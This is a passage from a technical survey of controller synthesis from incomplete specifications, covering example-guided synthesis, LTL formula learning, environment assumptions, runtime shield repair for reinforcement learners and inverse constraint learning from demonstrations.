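In the second phase, SynthLearn fills the holes. For each hole, it lists every combination of an output and a next state, including a new state, that still allows the formula to hold. It then picks one combination and creates a new state only if no existing state works.

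One hole in the arbiter is easy to fill. If process 2 asks again while it is waiting, the machine can grant its request and return to the first state, where nobody is waiting. But if process 1 asks while process 2 is waiting, neither existing state works as the next state. One of the two requests will still be open after this tick, so if the machine went to the first state and no more requests arrived, it would never grant the open one. If it granted process 1 and stayed in the state where process 2 is waiting, process 1 could ask at every tick and process 2 would never be served. If it granted process 2 or nobody and stayed there, a tick without requests would take it to the first state with process 1 still unserved. The algorithm therefore has to add a state in which process 1 is waiting, and this one state is enough to complete the machine.

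Merging makes the search harder than ordinary synthesis, because the controller must then behave the same way after every history that reaches the merged state. Balachander and colleagues prove that, for one simple kind of requirement, deciding whether a controller exists takes polynomial time, but deciding whether a given partial machine can be extended to one is EXPTIME-hard, even if the partial machine has just two states.

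The method was designed for safety requirements, but the core formula also contains two liveness properties. SynthLearn turns these into safety properties by limiting how many times a run may pass through states in which an obligation is still pending. For G(r₁ → F g₁), the limit k works like a deadline on each request. The algorithm starts with k = 0 and raises it until it finds a controller or reaches a bound beyond which none can exist.

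### What is proved and what is guessed

Any controller that SynthLearn returns satisfies the core formula on every run, whatever the environment does, and reproduces every example. If no such controller exists, the algorithm reports this. Balachander and colleagues prove these guarantees for every way of choosing among possible merges. Termination also depends on the rule about reusing existing states, since without it the algorithm could keep creating new states and never finish.

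Everything else about the controller is a guess. Neither trace covers the case where process 1 makes a request while process 2 is waiting. No formula forbids unrequested grants, so if the finished controller never gives one, it is because the merges happened to produce that behaviour. The designer can still write a formula for this rule afterwards and check the controller against it.

The car from the first section shows what can go wrong when the missing clause concerns safety. Suppose its designer leaves the wall out of the specification, keeps the deadline and supplies the correct speeds 1, 2, 2, 1, 0 as an example. The state at the end of this run has no outgoing transition, so the algorithm can merge it with the starting state. The resulting controller reproduces the example and then begins again with speed 1, which takes the car from d = 1 into the wall. The example run was safe at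 every step, but no algorithm could have inferred the wall from it.

A completeness theorem bounds the number of examples needed to remove the guessing. Let M be a controller that satisfies a safety requirement and has as few states as any machine with the same behaviour. Some finite set of examples makes the algorithm return exactly M, however it selects merges and completions, and adding further runs of M does not change the result. If M has n states and m transitions, m + n² examples are enough, and none needs to be longer than a constant multiple of n² ticks. For an arbiter with three states and four possible inputs, the bound is 12 + 9 = 21 examples. Balachander and colleagues extend the result to LTL through the reduction described above.

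The theorem shows that examples can lead the algorithm to any correct controller. This is of limited use to a designer, because the proof constructs the examples from M, the machine the designer does not yet have, and the output does not show whether the examples supplied so far are enough.

The running time is at worst doubly exponential in the length of the formula. Ordinary LTL synthesis is already 2EXPTIME-complete, so the examples don't worsen this bound. The time grows only polynomially with their total length. In practice, SynthLearn reuses a compact description of the winning positions that Acacia-Bonzai already computes, and each merge test takes time polynomial in the size of that description.

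### An elevator and an electric bicycle

Balachander and colleagues tried their prototype on four further problems. The first is an elevator with two floors. Its core formula requires the elevator to serve every floor where someone presses the button, to be at exactly one floor at any time and never to change floors with its doors open. Without examples, the tool produced a controller that sometimes moves the elevator between floors when nobody has called it. Adding three traces corrected this. In two of them the elevator stays where it is because nobody has called it from the other floor, and in the third it answers a call without delay. The tool generalised the first trace into a loop that keeps the elevator upstairs until somebody presses the button downstairs. It built the new controller in 3.10 seconds.

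The controller of an electric bicycle manages the rim brake, the motor assistance and a motor brake that recharges the battery. It must follow seven rules, including a speed limit for assistance. Given only these rules, both SynthLearn and Strix produced a single-state controller that never recharges the battery. The designer then gave SynthLearn two short scenarios, one for braking when the battery is not full and one for braking when it is. Irrelevant inputs could be left open, so the first scenario stood for eight concrete traces and the second for two. SynthLearn generalized from these to a controller that uses the motor brake to charge the battery whenever it is not full, adding only one state to those it had built from the examples.

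The other two problems are arbiters. In one, a grant to either process rules out any grant in the next tick. Strix returned a controller that ignores the requests. SynthLearn returned a similar one without examples, but produced a natural controller when given a few scenarios. In the other problem, a master process must get access immediately. The printed formulas for this arbiter cannot be complete, because a master that requested access at every tick would receive every grant, and no controller could serve any other process. Presumably the tool also received the assumption that the master sometimes pauses.

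All of these controllers are small. Balachander and colleagues also wrote the examples themselves, after inspecting the first controller for behaviour they disliked. This is sensible, but it relies on the designer noticing the bad behaviour. A designer can easily spot an elevator's pointless journeys in a diagram with four states, but might miss a rare unsafe response in a controller with thousands.

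### Learning a formula from positive and negative traces

When no core formula exists, a learner can look for a formula that is true of every positive trace and false of every negative one. Usually, many formulas fit. A learner can always build one by finding a formula that separates each pair of positive and negative traces and joining these into one long formula, but the result merely describes the sample. Most learners therefore look for the shortest formula that fits.

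The shortest formula that fits the example runs may still not capture the intended requirement. *Constrained LTL Specification Learning from Examples* (Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot that moves between regions A, B and R, where R is dangerous. In the positive trace, the robot visits A and then stays in B. In the negative trace, it starts in B, enters R and never leaves. A learner might return A ∧ X(G B), which means "start in A, then stay in B for ever". Even the formula A fits, since only the positive trace starts there. Neither formula prevents the robot from getting stuck in R.

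Their tool, ATLAS, lets the user restrict the formula's form, for example to G φ, where φ contains no temporal operators, and ask for certain statements to appear as often as possible. ATLAS translates the task into a MaxSAT problem, in which a solver must satisfy all the hard conditions and as many of the soft ones as possible. The variables describe the formula's structure and whether each part of it is true at each tick of each trace. The hard conditions require the whole formula to be true at the start of every positive trace and false at the start of every negative one. By default, the solver also favors small formulas.

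The traces have to be infinite, so each consists of a finite beginning followed by a loop that repeats for ever. Logs are finite, so a ten-minute recording of a robot in R does not show that it would have stayed there.

Zhang and colleagues show why constraints are useful with an algorithm in which two processes take turns in a critical section, code that only one process may run at a time. Flie, an existing learner, may describe a correct trace by the label of process 0's first instruction. More positive traces would not help, because every possible trace starts there. If the user asks for the form G φ, a learner that accepts templates may produce the property that process 0 returns to this instruction infinitely often, which is not a safety property. But if φ must contain no temporal operators and should mention both critical sections, ATLAS finds G ¬(cs₀ ∧ cs₁), the rule that the two processes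 are never in their critical sections together.

In another example, corrupt officials used a "back" button to change people's votes after they had left the booth. ATLAS listed the safety rules that separated the good traces from the bad, starting with the shortest. One rule allowed an official in the booth only while the machine is at the password stage. Experts had only implied the corresponding requirement for this machine.

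Zhang and colleagues compared ATLAS with Flie and with LTLSketcher, a learner that fills in templates. They counted a problem as solved if the tool found one of the formulas they had listed in advance within 180 seconds:

| Constrained problems | ATLAS | Flie | LTLSketcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual exclusion and freedom from deadlock (30) | 30 | 2 | 0 |
| Voting machine (10) | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Repairing a robot arm's specification (20) | 20 | 1 | 0 |
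| Weakening a rule that is too strict (78) | 53 | 30 | 11 |

The table mostly shows how much the constraints help. The other tools could not express them, so Flie had to enumerate formulas until it happened to find a suitable one. The difference was much smaller on 485 standard problems without constraints, where ATLAS took 67 seconds on average and Flie took 97, counting each timeout as 180 seconds.

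A user who can ask for a safety rule that mentions both critical sections already knows much of the answer, and Zhang and colleagues say that ATLAS is mainly for experts and tool builders. They tested whether it recovers the intended formulas but did not synthesise controllers from them. A wrong formula would matter more in synthesis, because a synthesis tool would accept the formula A, which a reader can recognise as useless as a description of the robot. The tool might then build a robot that starts in A and drives into R.

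### A probabilistic automaton with a known safety rule

Demonstrations show what people usually do as well as what they are willing to do. Watanabe, Renninger and colleagues (2025), in *Learning specifications for reactive synthesis with safety constraints*, keep this information by learning a probabilistic deterministic finite automaton (PDFA). Each state of a PDFA assigns a probability to every possible next symbol and to stopping. The probability of a run is the product of these probabilities along its path. The automaton accepts a run if its probability is greater than zero, and a higher probability means that the demonstrator prefers the run more.

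One of their examples is an underwater robot that should visit a shipwreck and a school of fish in either order. In their automaton, the run "nothing, shipwreck, nothing, fish" has probability 0.8 × 0.15 × 0.8 × 0.2 × 1 = 0.0192. Given 1,000 runs sampled from such an automaton, the learner recovered the correct structure and estimated each probability to within 0.02.

The learner also merges the states of a tree, but here each state carries a count of the demonstrations that pass through it. A parameter α controls how readily the learner merges states whose counts differ. Watanabe and colleagues show its effect in a small grid with lava, water, a drying carpet and charging stations. The robot should reach a charger, but if it gets wet it must dry off first. Five demonstrations with α = 0.4 gave a reasonable automaton. With α = 4, the learner merged so many states that the only remaining requirement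 was to reach a charger, so the automaton allowed the robot to enter lava and to charge while wet. Watanabe and colleagues describe the choice of α as an open problem.

Their solution is to write the safety rule as a formula and build it into the learning. The robot must never enter lava, and after touching water it may not charge until it has visited the carpet or stayed away from the charger for ten steps. There are two ways to impose such a rule:

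- *After learning.* The designer combines the finished PDFA with an automaton for the safety rule, removes every forbidden transition and rescales the remaining probabilities so that they again add up to one.
- *During learning.* The learner labels every state of the tree with the corresponding state of the safety automaton and merges two states only if their labels agree.

Both methods guarantee that the PDFA never accepts a run that breaks the rule. Watanabe and colleagues prove this for the second method by induction over the merges, assuming that no demonstration breaks the rule. At every stage, each transition of the learned automaton has a counterpart in the safety automaton, so the safety automaton accepts every run that the learned automaton accepts.

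The methods differ in how well they preserve the demonstrator's preferences. Removing transitions after learning changes the probabilities estimated from the data. In the test with five demonstrations and α = 4, applying the rule during learning instead of afterwards reduced the average error from 1.65 × 10⁻³ to 7.42 × 10⁻⁵, a factor of about 22. Applying the rule afterwards also produced an automaton with 13 states and 36 transitions, because it had to include most of the safety automaton. Applying it during learning produced a much smaller automaton. In tests with more demonstrations, this method still gave smaller and more accurate automata, although it took longer.

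A controller can then play a game against the environment in which it wins by completing an accepted run. Since preference and energy use may conflict, Watanabe and colleagues compute a range of controllers that trade one against the other, each with a guaranteed limit on both costs. In 1,000 simulated plays of the underwater task against random environments, the controller always completed the learned task within its limits. (The number of trade-offs is less certain. For the charging task the text reports eight and the table of benchmarks five.)

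The guarantee covers only the written rule, and the rest of the PDFA is inferred. In the grid, every demonstration that crossed the carpet reached the charger one step later, so the learner inferred that this was required. Only the demonstrator could say whether the pattern was required or a coincidence.

The written rule can also be wrong. In another experiment, a robot pours three liquors into a shaker, and the third must come last. The printed formula is G(o₂ → X(¬o₀ ∧ ¬o₁)), where o₂ is the third liquor. It forbids the other two only in the step right after o₂. If the robot could pour the third liquor, do nothing for one step and then pour the first, it would satisfy the formula but spoil the drink. The demonstrations always had the right order, so the learned task happened to include the ordering constraint missing from the safety formula.

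### Why positive runs cannot fix the rule

No collection of positive runs can refute the rule "everything is allowed". The opposite extreme, "only these runs are allowed", also fits, and there are usually infinitely many rules in between. For example, an arbiter's log without simultaneous grants is consistent with a rule that forbids them, but also with a rule that allows them when the arbiter never issued any.

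A learner that sees only positive runs may never reach the right rule, however many it sees. In 1967 E. Mark Gold showed this for surprisingly simple families of rules. In his setting, the learner receives an infinite list, in any order, that contains every word of an unknown language at least once and no other words. After each word it guesses a language. It *identifies the language in the limit* if, for every such list, its guesses eventually stop changing and the final guess is correct. Gold proved that no learner can do this for every language in a class that contains all finite languages and at least one infinite language. The regular languages form such a class.

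To see why, suppose a learner could, and let the infinite language consist of the words w₁, w₂, w₃ and so on. We show it w₁ repeatedly until it guesses {w₁}, as it eventually must. Then we show it w₂ until it guesses {w₁, w₂}, then w₃, and so on. The complete list contains every word of the infinite language, but the learner changes its guess infinitely often, so it fails on that language.

A safety requirement does not quite fit this description, because it allows infinitely many finite runs if the system can run for ever. But the same argument works for families of safety rules. For example, a learner can identify every rule of the form "the alarm rings at most n times", for n = 0, 1, 2 and so on, by always guessing the largest number of rings it has seen in any run. If the family also includes a rule that lets the alarm ring any number of times, no learner can identify every rule from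 positive runs. The learner has to settle on a limit of n if it sees only runs with at most n rings, so a list of examples can include a run with one more ring each time the learner settles, and the learner keeps changing its guess.

The theorem is about whole families of rules, so a learner can still be right in a particular case. For example, if the designer knows that the limit is at most five, positive runs will eventually reveal it. The learner needs some reason to prefer one rule that fits the runs to another.

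A *prior* provides such a reason by giving each rule a probability before any run is observed. Suppose an arbiter has four possible outputs per tick (no grant, a grant to either process, or both grants at once) and chooses uniformly among those its rule allows. Under "everything is allowed", each output has probability 1/4. Under "never both", each of the remaining three has probability 1/3. A run of 20 ticks without a double grant is therefore (4/3)²⁰, or about 315, times more probable under the stricter rule. The absence of a double grant counts as evidence here only because of the assumption about how the arbiter chooses. If the arbiter avoided double grants for an incidental reason, such as saving power, the same calculation would wrongly support "never both" as a rule. The prior must also make rules that permit only the recorded run very improbable, because such rules give that run a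 probability of 1.

A *minimality rule* chooses the simplest candidate. This discourages formulas that merely list the sample, but with positive runs alone it favours trivial ones. Zhang and colleagues warn that their learner may return a tautology, a formula that is true of every run. They suggest forbidding implications with the same formula on both sides, which removes p → p but not p ∨ ¬p. They also mention a method by Roy and colleagues that looks for the formula satisfied by the smallest set of runs. This avoids tautologies, but without a limit on formula length, the smallest set that fits is just the recorded runs.

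*Negative runs* rule out "everything is allowed" directly. Gold also showed that the regular languages become identifiable in the limit when the learner sees every word, labeled as belonging to the language or not. The learner can go through a fixed list of all finite-state machines and always guess the first one that fits the labels seen so far. But it never finds out that its guess is correct, and a small sample may resolve little of the ambiguity. The learner cannot tell from the robot's negative trace whether the mistake was to start in B, to enter R or to remain there.

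A known safety formula labels infinitely many runs as unacceptable, which no finite collection of negative runs can do. Watanabe and colleagues give this as one reason for including the formula. Some ambiguity remains, however, because all the demonstrations are still consistent with allowing everything the formula permits. If there is a second safety rule that nobody has written down, the known formula does not protect against breaking it.

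## When the environment or the controlled system is only partly known

A designer may know exactly what the controller must achieve but not how its surroundings will behave. The missing part is then an assumption about the environment or a model of the plant.

### If the assumptions hold, the guarantees hold

Designers usually write such requirements as an implication, assumptions → guarantees. It is true of every run on which the guarantees hold, and also of every run on which the assumptions fail. Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014), in *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, show the trouble this can cause with an arbiter that has requests r and grants g:

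(GF r ∧ G(r → X(¬r W g))) → G(r → X g)

The environment is assumed to keep making requests, but never to repeat one before it gets a grant. If it does so, the arbiter must grant each request in the next tick. An arbiter that never grants anything satisfies the whole formula, because after the first request the environment can only ask again too early or stop asking forever, and either choice breaks an assumption. Bloem and colleagues compare this to a football coach who promises to win if none of the players gets injured, and then injures one in the last few minutes.

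The environment can also violate an assumption without the controller causing it. Suppose an arbiter must answer each of two clients immediately but never grant both at the same time, on the assumption that they never make requests simultaneously. If they do so even once, the formula is true whatever happens afterwards, and the arbiter may ignore every later request.

Designers often write these requirements in GR(1), short for Generalized Reactivity of rank 1, a fragment of LTL in which both sides have the same simple form:

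(θᵉ ∧ G ρᵉ ∧ GF p₁ ∧ … ∧ GF pₘ) → (θˢ ∧ G ρˢ ∧ GF q₁ ∧ … ∧ GF qₙ)

Here e stands for the environment and s for the system. θ restricts the first state, ρ restricts every step between states, and the conditions p and q must hold infinitely often. In *Synthesis of Reactive(1) Designs*, Bloem, Jobstmann and colleagues solve the resulting games using a number of operations on sets of states that is quadratic in the number of states. This avoids the doubly exponential complexity of full LTL synthesis.

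GR(1) synthesis also uses a stricter form of the implication, in which the controller must keep its safety guarantees at least until the environment breaks a safety assumption. This excludes the arbiter that never grants, because it misses its first deadline before the environment has broken any safety assumption. But if the guarantee is only that every request is eventually granted, G(r → F g), the same arbiter is allowed again, because no finite wait violates that guarantee.

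### Computing the missing assumption

If a requirement has too few assumptions, the tool often reports that no controller exists. Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann (2008), in *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis*, compute an assumption that makes such a requirement realizable. Their example comes from a hardware design and has two inputs, req and cancel, and one output, grant. Every request must lead to a grant in some later tick, and no grant may follow directly after a cancel or another grant. An environment that cancels for ever defeats every controller. Several assumptions might prevent this:

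| Assumption | Does a controller now exist? | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| G ¬cancel | yes | The controller can ignore cancel altogether |
| GF ¬cancel | yes | Restricts the environment even when nobody makes a request |
| G(req → F ¬cancel) | no | Too weak |
| G(req → X F ¬cancel) | yes | Still applies after the grant has come |
| G(req → X F(¬cancel ∨ grant)) | yes | Weaker than the row above, but harder to find by hand |

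The third assumption fails because the only tick without a cancel may be the tick of the request itself. If the arbiter is giving a grant in that tick, it cannot give another in the next, and the environment can cancel in every tick from then on.

The environment must also be able to satisfy a useful assumption whatever the controller does. Otherwise the controller can satisfy the implication by making the assumption false, as the arbiter without grants did. *Planning and Synthesis Under Assumptions* (2018) shows that checking this condition for LTL is 2EXPTIME-complete, which makes it as hard as synthesis itself.

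There may be no single weakest assumption about the environment that makes a requirement achievable. Consider the requirement (out U in₁) ∨ (¬out U in₂). It is enough to assume that in₁ will come, because the controller can keep its output on until then. It is also enough to assume that in₂ will come, because the controller can keep its output off until then. The weaker assumption that one of the two will come is not enough, because the controller has to choose its output before it can detect which one.

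Chatterjee and colleagues avoid the problem by working on the game graph. They first compute the states from which the controller and the environment could satisfy the requirement by cooperating, then forbid every environment move that leaves this set. For safety requirements, a controller then exists if the starting state is in the set. The computation takes polynomial time and gives the unique smallest set of forbidden moves that leaves the controller's own choices free.

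For example, an arbiter may have to give a grant in the tick after each request but never in two consecutive ticks. The computed assumption is that no request arrives in a tick when the arbiter is giving a grant. The environment no longer has to obey this assumption once the arbiter makes a mistake. Most engineers would accept it.

Suppose the car from the first section starts at (4,3) on a road that may turn icy. From this state, the environment can force a crash. With the environment's cooperation, the car is safe wherever it would be safe on dry ground. The method therefore forbids ice only when the car has just chosen speed 1 at distance 2, speed 2 at distance 4, or speed 3 at distance 7. A controller now exists, but only under the assumption that the road never freezes at the moments when ice would be fatal. This assumption is minimal on the graph, but there is no reason to believe it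 holds.

Liveness requirements need a second step, which adds fairness conditions. Each condition requires the environment to make a certain move infinitely often if it has the opportunity infinitely often. Finding the smallest set of these conditions is NP-hard, so Chatterjee and colleagues instead find a set from which no condition can be removed.

Assumptions can also be found from the environment's winning strategy. When no controller exists, a tool can produce a counterstrategy, a machine that plays the environment's role and defeats every controller. *Synthesizing Approximate Implementations for Unrealizable Specifications* (2020) describes a method that uses a library of formula templates and user-supplied scenarios to strengthen the assumptions step by step until no counterstrategy remains. In the example with cancel, the counterstrategy cancels forever. The templates G ¬p and GF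 ¬p both yield assumptions that exclude it, but a user's scenario in which somebody cancels once would rule out the assumption from G ¬p. The scenarios thus add knowledge about the real environment that the game graph does not contain.

### Behaviour after an assumption breaks

Even a well-chosen assumption may turn out to be false. Bloem and colleagues propose four goals for a synthesized system:

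- *Be correct.* Meet the guarantees whenever the environment meets the assumptions.
- *Don't be lazy.* Meet the guarantees as well as possible in as many other situations as possible.
- *Never give up.* If the environment could prevent success, try anyway, because it may not.
- *Cooperate.* Where possible, let the environment keep its assumptions or help it to do so.

Standard synthesis from the implication ensures only that the system meets its guarantees while the assumptions about the environment hold. Bloem and colleagues illustrate why the system should also behave reasonably when the assumptions fail, using a flight control system that must work as long as fewer than 100 planes arrive at once. If more arrive, the formula would allow the system to stop serving all of them, although it could respond a little more slowly or turn one plane away.

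One remedy is *k-resilient* synthesis, which requires the controller to keep its guarantees despite up to k violations of the safety assumptions, as long as they are followed by a violation-free period long enough for it to recover. Robust synthesis instead counts the time steps in which assumptions and guarantees fail, and limits how much damage each violation may cause. Both optimise for the worst case, so the controller may still do less than it could when the environment is harmless.

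Aminof, De Giacomo and Rubin address the third goal with best-effort strategies. A strategy is best-effort if no other strategy succeeds against all the same environments and at least one more. They prove that computing one under LTL assumptions is 2EXPTIME-complete, the same as ordinary LTL synthesis. Bloem and colleagues found in 2014 that every approach they reviewed fell short of at least one of the goals.

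### Repairing a shield while it runs

All these methods fix the controller's response in advance. In November 2025, Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, proposed to change the specification during operation instead. A shield built from a GR(1) specification supervises a learning agent, and the repair works as follows:

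1. At every time step, a monitor compares the observed run with the written assumptions. If one is false, it pauses the agent.
2. ILASP, a program that learns logical rules from examples, weakens the assumptions until they allow the observed run.
3. Spectra, a GR(1) synthesis tool, checks whether the guarantees are still achievable. If they are, it computes a new winning region, and with it a new shield.
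4. If they are not, Spectra returns a counterstrategy. ILASP uses it to weaken the guarantees, and the two programs repeat this until a controller exists.

The first case study is a mine pump. The pump must run in the step after high water and must be off in the step after methane, because it could ignite the gas. The specification assumes that high water and methane never occur together. When they do, the repair deletes this assumption. The two guarantees then conflict, so the repair weakens the first so that the pump has to run only if there is high water and no methane.

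The formulas don't determine which guarantee to give up. Georgescu and colleagues give up the rule about high water because they assume that pumping while methane is present is more dangerous, and a person has to supply that assumption.

They trained each learner for 200,000 steps in a mine where the assumption held, and then tested it in one where it could fail. The reward is negative because it counts the costs of pumping, switching and high water. Success means meeting the repaired guarantees:

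| Controller in the changed mine | Mean reward | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed controller from the original specification | −821 | 0 |
| Fixed controller from the repaired specification | −1,018 | 1.00 |
| Learner without a shield | −672 | 0 |
| Learner with a static shield for both guarantees | −747 | 0 |
| Learner with the adaptive shield | −765 | 1.00 |
| Two learners trained to limit violations (CPO, PPO-Lag) | −780 and −691 | 0.01 each |

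The adaptive shield replaced 19 per cent of the learner's actions. It earned slightly less reward than the static shield but did much better than the only other controller that met the guarantees.

The second case study is the Atari game Seaquest, in which a submarine rescues divers and must not run out of oxygen. The specification assumes that each step under water uses one unit of oxygen, but in the test the rate doubled once 48 of the 64 units were left. The repaired specification kept the oxygen rule but no longer required the submarine to reach divers in two of the depth zones. With the adaptive shield, the learner never ran out of oxygen and scored 58.8 on average. The shield from the original specification failed in every test. A shield built in advance from the repaired specification scored 75.6. The two learners trained to limit violations also never ran out of oxygen, but scored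 only about 20.

The threshold of 48 was luckily high enough for the submarine to surface. The submarine rises 4 units per step from a maximum depth of 92, so it needs at most 23 steps, which use 46 units of oxygen at the doubled rate. The original shield would have allowed the submarine to be at the bottom with 40 units of oxygen left. If the rate had doubled then, the submarine would have run out of oxygen on the way up, and no repair could have saved it. A monitor detects a false assumption only after the environment has broken it, which may be too late for a repair to help.

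The monitor cannot detect violations of some assumptions. In an extended version of the mine, high water must always clear eventually, which requires assuming that two consecutive steps without methane will always occur again. No finite run can refute this assumption, so the most the monitor can do is issue a warning after a long wait.

Georgescu and colleagues prove that the repaired assumptions allow the observed run, that a controller exists for the new specification, and that neither the assumptions nor the guarantees are stricter than before. But a repair that deleted every assumption and guarantee would also meet these conditions. The method guards against such a repair only by trying smaller changes first. The repaired shield is therefore correct for its new specification, but that specification may omit a guarantee the designer considered essential.

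### A controller for plants that arrive later

Without a model of the plant, the backward computation has no transitions to work with. *Synthesis of Universal Safety Controllers* (Finkbeiner, Metzger and colleagues, 2025) solves as much of the problem as possible from the formula alone. It attaches to each controller output a *prophecy*, which is a condition on the plant under which that output is safe.

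In the running example, the controller's output must equal the plant's for as long as the environment keeps a signal on. The controller must choose its output before it sees the plant's, so no single controller works with every plant. The universal controller may output "true" if the plant is about to output "true", and "false" if the plant is about to output "false". Once the environment switches its signal off, either output is safe with any plant.

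To compute the conditions, the method first translates the formula into a safety automaton, which tracks how far a run has got and whether it has broken the rule. For a state q of this automaton and an output α, the prophecy is

κ(q, α) = { plants P : some controller that starts with α keeps every run with P from q safe }.

A plant can respond differently to each sequence of inputs, so its behaviour forms a branching tree. The method represents every prophecy by a tree automaton, a machine that accepts or rejects whole trees. This automaton has only two more states than the safety automaton. When a model of a particular plant becomes available, a second algorithm explores the plant and the universal controller together. At each step, it picks an output whose prophecy the plant satisfies.

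Finkbeiner and colleagues prove that this always yields a correct controller if one exists for the plant. Every correct controller for that plant also respects the prophecies, so the universal controller excludes no correct controller. The algorithm checks each prophecy against the plant model, so nobody has to guess the future. The designer doesn't need that model during the first stage, but does need it when the controller goes into service.

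### Learned prophecies and the final check

Tree automata are expensive to check and hard for people to read. In November 2025, Finkbeiner, Metzger and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Safety Controllers with Learned Prophecies*, replaced them with short formulas learned from a few example plants. Their example is a scheduler that must assign each incoming task to one of two processors and never overload either:

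G(task → X(asgn₁ ∨ asgn₂)) ∧ G ¬overload

In the example plant, a processor stays busy for one step after receiving a task. An ordinary synthesis tool would typically return a scheduler that alternates between the processors, which works for this plant but fails if tasks take longer.

For each state and output, the learning tool, UCLearn, keeps one set of plants for which the output is certainly safe and another for which it might be safe. The first set starts empty, and the second starts with every plant. UCLearn solves the safety game for the example plant and sorts the plant's behaviour from each of its states into safe and unsafe cases. A separate learner then looks for a formula in computation tree logic (CTL) that is true of the safe cases and false of the unsafe ones. CTL can express what happens in all or some of a plant's possible futures. For the scheduler, the learned prophecy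 is that a task may go to a processor that is not signalling "busy".

This rule also works for larger plants that have enough processors and use the signal in the same way. It fails on a plant that signals "busy" only once a processor is overloaded. UCLearn therefore adds a model check, which tests every run that the new plant and the proposed controller can produce together. If some run breaks the formula, UCLearn solves the game for the new plant, learns new prophecies and builds another controller. In the example, the new prophecies refer to a coming overload instead of the unreliable signal. If the plant has a correct controller, the procedure eventually finds one, even if the first prophecies were wrong.

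Finkbeiner and colleagues tested UCLearn on a robot that must avoid obstacles on a grid. The prophecies it learned from a single two-by-two grid worked on larger grids, and UCLearn was more than ten times as fast as both standard synthesis and the version with tree automata. On a benchmark with requests, grants and cancellations, it was up to eight times as fast as standard synthesis. These gains depend on the learned prophecies fitting the new plant, because otherwise UCLearn has to solve the game it was meant to avoid.

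The final check requires a known requirement because it compares each run with the safety automaton that UCLearn built from the formula. The labels "safe" and "unsafe" in the learning step come from the same automaton. A badly learned prophecy therefore slows synthesis but cannot lead to an unsafe controller, provided that the plant model is accurate (a model estimated from measurements has statistical error). A learner that infers the requirement itself from example runs lacks this protection because it has no independent formula to check the result against. Even when the formula is known, the final check cannot detect that the designer forgot a clause.

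## Inferring forbidden states from safe demonstrations

A learner cannot rule out from safe demonstrations that everything is allowed unless it also knows what the expert was trying to achieve. Suppose a delivery driver who wants to save time goes round three sides of a park, although a road runs straight through it. Something on that road was probably off limits. A learner can therefore find evidence that a behaviour is unsafe without anyone having to try it. Researchers call this *inverse constraint learning*. It is the counterpart of inverse reinforcement learning, which recovers an unknown reward from demonstrations and usually takes the constraints as given.

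### What the expert passed up

Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, make the inference exact. Every trajectory ξ has a cost c(ξ), such as its length or fuel use, which is a reward with the sign reversed. If the expert's trajectory is ξ*, the learner considers the set

{ ξ : c(ξ) < c(ξ*), and ξ obeys the dynamics, the control limits and the task's start and goal }.

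If ξ* was the cheapest safe trajectory, every trajectory in this set must break the unknown constraint somewhere. The inference does not show where.

It also depends on three assumptions. First, the learner must know the reward. If the driver went round the park to avoid a toll, a learner that counts only minutes will conclude that the toll road is forbidden. Learning the constraint as one more penalty in the reward doesn't help, because the learner then cannot tell whether the expert was avoiding the penalty or pursuing the original goal. (A later section deals with unknown rewards.)

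Second, the expert must be close to optimal, since a shortcut the driver never noticed looks the same as a forbidden one. Chou and colleagues allow for a suboptimal expert by assuming that the expert's cost is at most 1 + δ times the lowest possible. Only trajectories whose cost is below c(ξ*)/(1 + δ) then count as unsafe. With δ = 0.5 and distance as the cost, a six-kilometre detour implies only that routes shorter than four kilometres are unsafe.

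Third, the learner must know the dynamics. If it overestimates the tyres' grip, it will count impossibly fast trajectories through a bend as options the driver rejected, and may infer a speed limit that does not exist. If it underestimates the grip, it will leave out faster trajectories that the driver could have taken but didn't. Even with correct dynamics, the learner may recover the backward reachable tube instead of the failure set, as the next section explains.

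The demonstrations must also be safe. If an expert passes through a forbidden area even once, the learner will treat that area as allowed.

### Cheaper trajectories and an integer program

Chou and colleagues divide the space into cells and give each cell i an unknown Oᵢ, which is 1 if the cell is forbidden and 0 otherwise. Each demonstration and each cheaper trajectory adds one condition:

- Over the cells of a demonstration, the sum of the Oᵢ is 0.
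- Over the cells of a cheaper trajectory, the sum of the Oᵢ is at least 1.

An integer program, a search for whole numbers that satisfy such conditions, then finds a map of forbidden cells that fits all the evidence.

In an example with ten cells, a robot moves up, down, left or right between neighbouring cells. Each move costs 1, and only cell 3 is forbidden.

| 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
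| 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

With no evidence, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible maps. The expert first travels from cell 1 to cell 5 in six moves, along the top row through cells 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10. This shows that seven cells are safe and leaves eight maps. The only shorter route takes four moves along the bottom row, so at least one of cells 2, 3 and 4 must be forbidden (O₂ + O₃ + O₄ ≥ 1). This rules out the map with no forbidden cells, leaving seven.

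To find out whether a cell is certainly forbidden, the learner sets its Oᵢ to 0 and runs the program again. If no solution exists, every map that fits the evidence forbids the cell. Here, setting O₃ = 0 still leaves solutions in which cell 2 or cell 4 is forbidden, so the learner cannot yet certify any cell as forbidden.

In a second demonstration, the expert travels from cell 2 to cell 4 through cells 7, 8 and 9. This takes four moves, while the direct route through cell 3 takes two. Cells 2 and 4 are now known to be safe, so setting O₃ = 0 leaves no solution. The learner has therefore certified that cell 3 is forbidden, which leaves only the correct map.

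If cells 3 and 4 are both forbidden, the learner cannot identify the forbidden cells exactly. The expert travels from cell 2 to cell 5 along the top row, from which the learner infers that at least one of cells 3 and 4 is forbidden. Three maps remain possible (only 3, only 4, or both). No further demonstration can distinguish them, because a route that enters only one of the two cells, such as 9, 4, 5, is never shorter than a safe route such as 9, 10, 5.

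Chou and colleagues found the same limit on a five-by-five grid with a U-shaped forbidden region, where the robot could also move diagonally. After four demonstrations, 256 maps were consistent with the safe routes alone. Adding the lower-cost routes reduced the number to three, and no other task could have reduced it further.

On a small grid, a program can list all the lower-cost routes. For continuous motion, Chou and colleagues sample them with a method called *hit-and-run*. It starts from one lower-cost trajectory, picks a random direction in the space of trajectories, moves a random distance without leaving the lower-cost set, and repeats. In the long run, the samples are spread evenly over the set.

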